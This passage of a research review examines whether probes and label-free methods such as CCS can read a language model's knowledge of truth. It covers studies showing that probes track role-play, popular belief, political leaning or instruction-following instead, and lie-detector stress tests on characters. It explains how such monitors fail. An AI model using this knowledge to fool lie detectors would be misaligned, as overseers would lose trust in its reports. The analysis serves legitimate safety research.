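In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Fabien Roger tested how many different probes CCS could find. He trained 20 CCS probes one after another, requiring each probe's direction to be at right angles to those of all the earlier probes. He used UnifiedQA and the base model GPT-J, and only datasets on which a probe trained with labels was at least 90% accurate.

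When Roger trained on all the datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. The drop was especially small on UnifiedQA, where accuracy went from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second. Combinations of these probes often worked well too. Roger concluded that identifying the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits of information, since there are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to include or leave out each of 20 directions.

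Burns answered that the probes might be different directions for the same feature. Roger gave a simple example in which every true statement has the activations (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, …, −1). With 20 dimensions, 20 probes could each use a different dimension and all classify every statement correctly, even though the probes would be at right angles to one another.

Roger also subtracted the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones and projected out the resulting direction. Accuracy then fell to about 50%, even for a probe trained with labels. Burns took this to suggest that the models had just one truth-like feature.

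Projecting out this direction removes the linear information about the labels, but that doesn't show that the information came from one feature. The projection makes the average activations of true and false statements equal, and the LEACE proof shows that equal averages are enough to prevent any linear classifier trained with a standard loss from telling the statements apart. This would happen even if truth and popular belief had separate directions.

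Comparing the 20 probes on common misconceptions would be more informative. Roger's datasets were mostly ordinary language tasks, on which a probe for truth and a probe for popular belief would usually agree. His result shows that CCS doesn't identify a unique direction, but it doesn't show how many different sets of answers the directions represent.

His other results also give mixed support to the idea of a short list. CCS found roughly the same direction from different random starting points, at least on datasets where it was accurate, and one probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as separate probes. This suggests that the datasets share a feature. But on some easy datasets, untrained, random probes were 75% accurate on average when scored by the more accurate of their two readings, so high accuracy is weak evidence that CCS has found anything special.

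The probes often violated the negation rule on new examples as well, accepting or rejecting both a statement and its negation. A probe that gave every statement a score of 0.4 would have a loss of 0.4² + (0.4 + 0.4 − 1)² = 0.2, and the CCS probes sometimes did worse. Burns's plan to list every feature with a low loss would need a more reliable way to find them.

### Directions that change with the task or prompt

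Later studies question whether there is a single direction for truth. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared probes trained on different datasets to predict whether a model's answers are right. The cosine between their directions was usually below 0.5. It was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two similar collections of factual questions, and probes trained on one worked well on the other.

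But probes with directions at right angles can still give identical answers, as Roger's example shows. In the 2025 study, the cosine between probe directions explained only about 35% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one task worked on another task's data. So low cosines are better evidence against a single universal direction than against a shared source of knowledge.

A change in the prompt can have a similar effect. Poulis and colleagues found that adding an instruction to judge correctness made the truth directions for some factual tasks almost perpendicular to the original ones in early and middle layers. Probes for arithmetic were less sensitive to the instruction. A probe fitted under one prompt may not detect the same information under another, even if the model still has it.

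### When the model plays a role

More direct evidence comes from changing the model's role. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3, a family of Google chat models, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe for factual answers on labelled yes-or-no questions, then measured how far apart it placed the right and wrong answers at different points in a conversation.

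When the user told the model that it was "opposite day", the probe scored wrong answers above right ones after a few examples of reversed answers. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which was factual, so they added opposite-day examples, with the correct factual labels, to the training data for their later probes.

Even these probes reversed on some questions. In one experiment, researchers replayed a conversation in which the model spoke about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The probe still classified most correct answers to general science questions as factual, but it reversed on questions about the conversation's subject. A conversation about whether the model was conscious had a similar effect. When the model played both sides of a debate about its consciousness,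 the probe's classifications switched back and forth as the model changed roles.

The effect was slightly weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version than in the 27-billion-parameter one, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. CCS was less reliable than the labelled probes. It usually did better than chance without a conversation but worse than chance on questions related to a long conversation, and it sometimes failed on general questions too.

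Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role-play, not as changes in what the model knows. The switching during the debate supports this, since it would be strange for the model to lose and regain the same knowledge every turn. A different direction might still have carried the factual answer, but a user who relied on the original probe would have gotten the character's answer.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much more stability. They had chat models play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and tested false claims that people of the character's time believed, such as that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". For comparison, they wrote claims on the same topics that were also false but that the character would have rejected.

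They rescaled each probe's scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also had the model assert a claim, told it that many experts disagreed, and checked whether it stood by the claim. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training.

| Training | Shift toward "true" | Stands by the claim | Uses the claim in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
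| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training is a longer procedure that trains a model on a written description of a character and the character's reflections about itself. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples, here harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. The last row is not directly comparable with the others because its probe result covers claims that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, while its other two results cover a wider range of false claims.

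Prompting or briefly training a model to play Darwin changed what it said much more than what the probe detected. When challenged, the model often withdrew a false claim while staying in character. This fits Mallen and colleagues' finding that the right answer can still be read from a model that has learned to give a wrong one. But deeper training did change what the probe detected, so a model's view of the facts isn't fixed.

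Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish false claims that people of the time believed from those they would have rejected. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. This is one of the more encouraging results for separating truth from popular belief, because it suggests that a chat model can represent the two separately. However, both probes needed labels, and beliefs that people have since abandoned may be easier to separate from truth than misconceptions that are still common.

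The truth probe was imperfect. After the brief character training, the era's false beliefs scored 0.43 on average, almost halfway to "true". Since the shift was only 0.05, they must have scored about 0.38 beforehand. False claims that the character would have rejected had similar scores, so popular belief is probably not the main reason the false beliefs scored this high. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly track how coherent or likely a statement is.

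The two studies' results may differ because the pretence was more explicit in one than in the other. Lampinen and colleagues saw much smaller changes when the model had written a science-fiction story than when it had played a character in a conversation. An instruction to play Darwin makes the pretence explicit, as a story does, whereas the chakra conversation presented the strange claims as the model's own. Neither study tests this explanation directly, and the two also used different models, questions and probes.

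### Whether assistant training creates a default view

Both studies used chat models, whose training might have given them a default view that a base model lacks. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a default character. They prompted three chat models to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and averaged the activations for each role. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the model's usual assistant character, which lay near one end of this range.

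The researchers could repeat the analysis on the base version of one of the models, Gemma 2 27B. Its main directions of variation were nearly identical to those of the assistant-trained version, so assistant training seems to select a position among characters that the base model can already represent. In the base models they tested, pushing the activations toward the assistant's end mainly produced helpful human characters such as consultants and coaches.

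The default was also not very stable. Coding and other practical tasks kept the models close to the assistant character, but conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature often moved them away from it. Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" a model to its assistant character. This could help explain why a conversation about consciousness so strongly affected the probes in Lampinen and colleagues' study, although that study didn't measure distance from the assistant character.

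A model can have a default character without having a default view of the facts. Lu and colleagues measured how much a model sounded like the assistant, not whether its factual answers stayed the same. An assistant could stay in character while saying that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, particularly if the people who rated its training answers believed it.

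## Tests in which truth competes with a more salient feature

A label-free method has to separate the right answers from everything else the model represents. Most benchmarks make this easier than it would be in practice because they contain no feature more prominent than truth. Canavan and colleagues built datasets with such a feature and used them to test CCS, the principal-component shortcut, bootstrapped prompting and several newer methods.

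The experiments simulate a user who has unlabelled examples of a hard task and, for some methods, labelled examples of a much easier one. The user doesn't know which distractors the data contain. Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, judges each claim without first writing out any reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues had already shown that planted words and opinions can mislead label-free probes. The newer tests add naturally occurring distractors and methods that use labels from the easier task.

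### A professor, punctuation and tense

The first dataset uses the same GSM8K problems as the retest of cluster normalisation. Each problem comes with one correct and one incorrect solution, and a claim that the first solution is more correct. Canavan and colleagues added a distracting feature to one of the two solutions, chosen at random, so the feature was unrelated to which solution was correct.

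| Feature added to one solution | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor gives the same answer | Falls by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stays within 5 points |
| Past or future tense instead of present | Stays within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor did the most damage because his opinion is the most salient of the three features. That is plausible, but they infer the salience from the damage and don't measure it separately. The professor's opinion is also the only one of the three features that is evidence about the correct answer. In ordinary text, a professor is usually right about school mathematics, so a model that predicts text well should take his answer into account.

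This makes the professor a better stand-in for popular belief, which is also usually right. But the professor in the experiment is right only half the time, and this makes the problem much easier to see. Suppose a method is right on 80% of the original problems and follows the professor on a third of the modified ones. Its accuracy falls to

⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 50% = 70%.

If the professor were right 90% of the time, as the popular answer was in the earlier set of 100 questions, following him equally often would give

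⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 90% ≈ 83%.

The method would look better on the benchmark because it followed the distractor.

### Questions about facts, answers about politics

LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. Canavan and colleagues asked about each property by changing only the claim in the prompt, from "The given statement is politically left-wing" to "The given political statement is factually correct".

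When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched leaning better than factual correctness, as they should. When it asked about factual correctness, the answers still matched leaning better, except for methods that combined many principal-component probes.

The result could partly reflect missing knowledge. An 8-billion-parameter model may not have learned whether a politician quoted the right unemployment figure, and a method that can't separate statements by truth has to separate them by another feature. But the success of the combined probes suggests that the activations contained at least some information about the facts, which the other methods missed.

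The third dataset, Civil Comments, contains comments from news sites. Canavan and colleagues asked whether each comment was sexually explicit, and some comments were also toxic. For every label-free or easy-label method except bootstrapped prompting, the answers matched toxicity at least about as well as they matched sexual explicitness. This error differs from believing a myth because calling a comment toxic doesn't require a false belief. But it shows that methods often fail to find the desired concept even when the prompt names it.

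In the earlier experiments with Alice and Bob, ending every prompt with a question about factual correctness greatly improved the shortcut, but most methods still failed on LIAR with a similar question. This may be because Bob's errors came from light fine-tuning, whereas political leaning is a feature the model learned from its whole training text.

The two exceptions also don't solve the problem. Canavan and colleagues report that the combined principal-component probes avoided political leaning on LIAR but did not avoid toxicity on Civil Comments, where bootstrapped prompting did best. A user without labels would not know which method to trust on a new task.

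### What easy labels can rule out

A user who can't label hard questions may still be able to label easy ones and train on those, hoping the result carries over to the hard ones. This is called easy-to-hard generalisation. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to the other tasks. In preliminary tests on the modified mathematics problems, adding more kinds of simple statement made little difference.

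*Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though better on those with "and". But training on easy labels does little to separate truth from popular belief, because popular belief is right on easy questions.

A short calculation shows how little they help. Let T and B again be the true and popular answers, 1 for yes and −1 for no. Suppose the model represents them along perpendicular directions, with features of length t and b, and nothing else varies. On every easy question T = B, so the training data never show the two features apart. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, then gives each feature a weight in proportion to its length. Up to a constant factor, the score of a new question is

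Tt² + Bb².

On a disputed question B = −T, so the score becomes T(t² − b²). If the popular-belief feature is 10% longer than the truth feature (b = 1.1t), the score is −0.21Tt², and the probe gives the popular answer to every disputed question. The principal-component shortcut fails under the same condition. In this idealised case, correct labels on easy questions only help identify which end of the probe means "true", no matter how many there are.

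The outcome would change if the user added one correctly labelled question on which the popular answer is wrong. A probe that gets both this question and the easy ones right must give truth more influence than popularity, whatever the lengths of the two features, so it will get every other disputed question right too. With real, noisy activations, the user would need many such questions. They would also have to be about misconceptions that someone has already exposed, so a probe might learn to recognise famous myths instead of truth.

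Training on easy labels may also generalize poorly to hard problems for reasons unrelated to popular belief. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes conflicting findings on this. Hase and colleagues found that training on easy data often worked about as well as training on hard data, even for hard problems, but other researchers found otherwise.

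To get a finer measure, Kordi and colleagues estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the results of thousands of models. Their formula gives a model of ability θ a probability of

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

of answering a question of difficulty β correctly. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one that is a unit higher has a 73% chance. They sorted each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the others.

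Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest group did well on neighbouring groups but much worse from about the middle of the scale upwards. When the gap in difficulty was large enough, training could leave a model less accurate than it had been without training. On GSM8K, the Qwen models generalised moderately, but the Llama models did not generalise for most groups.

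These results are for fine-tuned chat models, so they don't apply directly to a probe on a base model. But the difference between comparing two numbers and checking a politician's claim is probably larger than any difference within one benchmark. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* likewise warns that easy data work less well when they are very different from the hard data.

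Kordi and colleagues also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little relation to how difficult questions were for the models. A user who chooses the easy set by human standards may therefore include questions that are hard for the model. But Kordi and colleagues' formula would rank a question as very hard if almost every model repeated the same popular myth, even if the question were one line long and any encyclopaedia had the answer.

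### Adding easy labels to the CCS loss

Canavan and colleagues proposed two remedies. One combines the two kinds of training into a single loss:

CCS loss on the hard, unlabelled questions + λ × supervised loss on the easy, labelled questions,

where λ sets the balance. The idea is that each part makes up for a weakness of the other. CCS finds features that are prominent in the task the user cares about, but they may be the wrong ones. The easy labels indicate the right concept, but in data that may be very different. A probe with a low total loss should be one that is prominent on the hard questions and correct on the easy ones.

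This didn't work reliably. On LIAR, the combined probe's answers still matched political leaning better than they matched the facts, and on Civil Comments they matched toxicity about as well as, or better than, they matched sexual explicitness.

One possible reason is that a single probe can lower the supervised loss with one feature and the CCS loss with another. Suppose the probe gives the truth feature a weight of 1 and the political leaning feature a weight of 3. Statements about numbers have no political leaning, so the leaning feature is close to zero on them, the probe answers correctly, and the supervised loss is low. On political statements the leaning feature dominates, and the CCS loss is low because leaning reverses between the two halves of a contrast pair. Canavan and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it suggests that easy labels can exclude a distractor only if the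 distractor gives wrong answers on the easy questions.

Popular belief gives the right answers on the labeled examples. A probe that used only the popular-belief feature would have both a low supervised loss and a low CCS loss, so the combined loss is even less able to rule out this probe than one that uses political leaning.

### Combining many probes

The other remedy is based on the possibility that truth is a prominent feature, even if it isn't the most prominent one. Canavan and colleagues took a weighted sum of the scores from 128 or 256 probes, which were either random directions or the leading principal components. They tried two ways of setting the weights.

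Consensus weighting combines the probes without labels. It adds them one at a time and compares each probe's answers on the training set with those of the combination so far. A probe that agrees on more than half the examples gets a weight of 1, and any other gets −1, so that probes pointing in opposite directions don't cancel out.

The second way uses labels on the easy questions to weight each probe by its AUROC on them. The weight is proportional to exp((AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1), so a probe with an easy AUROC of 0.9 (e⁴ ≈ 55) gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6 (e¹ ≈ 2.7).

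Using easy questions to set the weights could explain why a combination of components does not track political leaning, but the same arithmetic shows why it might still track popular belief. The table gives invented values for three components. Each component's contribution is the spread of its scores multiplied by its relative weight.

| What the component tracks | Spread of scores | AUROC on easy questions | Relative weight | Contribution |
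|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0.9 | 20 | 20 |
| Political leaning | 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 3 |
| Popular belief | 3 | 0.9 | 20 | 60 |

Truth easily outweighs political leaning here, although leaning varies three times as much. But popular belief does as well as truth on the easy questions, so it gets the same weight and keeps the advantage of its greater spread. Giving every probe equal spread would remove that advantage, but accuracy fell when Canavan and colleagues tried this on the problems with the professor.

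Consensus weighting has a different weakness. Random probes agree mainly because they all pick up some of whatever varies most in the activations, so aligning their signs and adding them tends to strengthen the most prominent feature, which is the one the user is trying to avoid. Principal components are uncorrelated on the training data by construction, so whether two of them agree slightly more or less than half the time is weak guidance.

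Voting has the same difficulty if the voters share their mistakes. If 15 voters are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and make independent errors, the majority is right about 95% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and their agreement adds no information.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on legal questions. The models' majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but when models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A user without labels wouldn't have known which model was best, so the majority answer might still have been a sensible choice.

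Using models from different providers may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that model judges from different providers are about as correlated as those from the same provider.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports better results. A panel of four models from different families was unanimously wrong on only 6 of 198 very hard science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. Two of the six were grading mistakes. At least one of the others came from an assumption all four models made, and no method based on agreement can detect such errors.

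*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves a related limit for repeated answers from one model. If wrong answers are spread evenly over at least two alternatives, agreement above 50% guarantees that the leading answer is right. If only one wrong answer is possible, even unanimous agreement doesn't guarantee this. The true-or-false claims that label-free methods judge always have exactly one wrong answer, so the spread of wrong answers can never reveal a shared misconception.

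### Larger models and real false beliefs

The tests with distractors used a very small model by 2026 standards. Canavan and colleagues also had it answer without reasoning, even though working through a school mathematics problem makes a model less dependent on a professor's opinion. They did not test methods that fine-tune the model, such as the one Wen and colleagues used to train a chat assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet.

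They also did not test weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses this case mathematically. Part of the strong model's error comes from misleading correlations in its training, and it learns less of the misleading feature if the two models represent that feature differently. The models seem unlikely to represent popular beliefs differently, since both would have learned them from much the same text.

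*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up with larger models. It tested probes trained with labels, so its results don't measure how well label-free methods work, but they show which kinds of outside information help. Three chat models with 27 to 70 billion parameters played 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, an astrologer and a medieval physician. The study paired each character's false answer with a true answer that the model had given as an ordinary assistant.

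In the first version of the test, the true and false answers followed different prompts, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character's prompt. The second version placed both answers after the character's prompt. Three further tests set truth against one distractor at a time:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains examples that reward wrong answers, so the model expects another wrong answer.
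- **The character's belief.** The prompt states, for example, that Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13.
- **Compliance.** The correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it.

The table gives the AUROC of four probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
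|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Contrast between honest and untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Simple facts plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first three probes look similar under different prompts, but the third falls far below chance when both answers follow the same prompt. All three fail badly on compliance. They apparently learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions, which usually coincides with truth in their training data.

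The last probe is von Klinski and colleagues' own. Its training data has the same kinds of simple statement as the first probe's, plus one extra topic and some prompts that order the model to give the wrong answer. The labels for those prompts still mark the factually correct answer as true. In these examples the false answer is both the one that follows the order and the one the model is more likely to give, so a probe that tracks instruction-following or likelihood gets them wrong.

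The perfect scores on the three separate tests are not surprising, since von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data with these distractors in mind. With the characters, this probe scored at least 0.900 in all three models, which is more impressive because the training data contained no astrologers or flat-earthers.

This agrees with the calculation about easy labels, since simple facts were enough once truth and the distractor disagreed in some of the examples. For popular belief, the same remedy would mean including labelled misconceptions, which von Klinski and colleagues didn't try. Their characters also hold mostly unpopular beliefs. Most people think that the Earth is round and goes around the Sun, so a probe for popular belief would also do well on many of these questions. They also excluded any question that the model got wrong as an ordinary assistant, which would remove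 misconceptions that the assistant repeats.

The study also gives reason to be cautious about an earlier result. Sturgeon and colleagues found that having a model play Darwin barely changed what a truth probe detected. They had trained the probe on plain text and checked that it still worked on simple facts in chat format, where its AUROC was 0.92 on Llama 3.3 70B. But von Klinski and colleagues' version of a plain-text probe scored only 0.628 on the characters' answers from the same model, even with different prompts. A probe can evidently work on simple facts but be unreliable on a character's statements.

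The list of distractors is probably incomplete as well. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three separate tests but scored 0.171 when the true and false answers followed the same character's prompt. An unlisted distractor must have caused the low score, and von Klinski and colleagues don't know what it is.

### How a failure could go unnoticed

Researchers found all these failures by comparing a method's answers with the correct ones. A user who already had the correct answers would have little need for label-free elicitation. Canavan and colleagues give the example of looking for AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. An inadequate method could seem to work there until it failed catastrophically.

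With popular belief, the remaining checks would miss the problem, and some would even favour the wrong method. Suppose the popular answer is wrong on 10 of the same 100 questions, and the people checking the answers share the popular view.

| Check | Perfect truth detector | Perfect popularity detector |
|---|---|---|
| CCS loss | Zero | Zero |
| Accuracy on easy questions | 100% | 100% |
| Apparent accuracy when people check all 100 | 90% | 100% |

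The checkers would mark the truth detector's ten most valuable answers as errors. A user who chose between the detectors by spot checks would pick the popularity detector, and more checks would only make the user more confident in that choice.

Confidence scores are not a reliable warning either. In another experiment, using Llama 3.1 70B, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political claims about values that have no objectively correct answer, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. The figure would be 50% if a method were equally confident about both subjects and close to 100% if it gave every political claim the same middling score. No label-free or easy-label method reached 60%, although some ranked the mathematics solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8.

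Some of these methods learned only to distinguish mathematics from politics. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapped prompting classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. This weakens the earlier proposal to identify a model's own knowledge by its confidence on questions people have not answered, because a method can be just as confident on questions that have no correct answer.

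A method might do better if it could also answer "neither". In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) trained a probe to detect a third kind of signal, distinct from true and false, which they report finding in 16 models. That probe could help set aside questions without an answer, but it would not flag the claim that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, because that claim is simply false.

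Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on datasets with built-in distractors, because results on ordinary benchmarks are likely to be too optimistic. They add that a method could pass all of their tests and still fail on a real task with a distractor that nobody anticipated.
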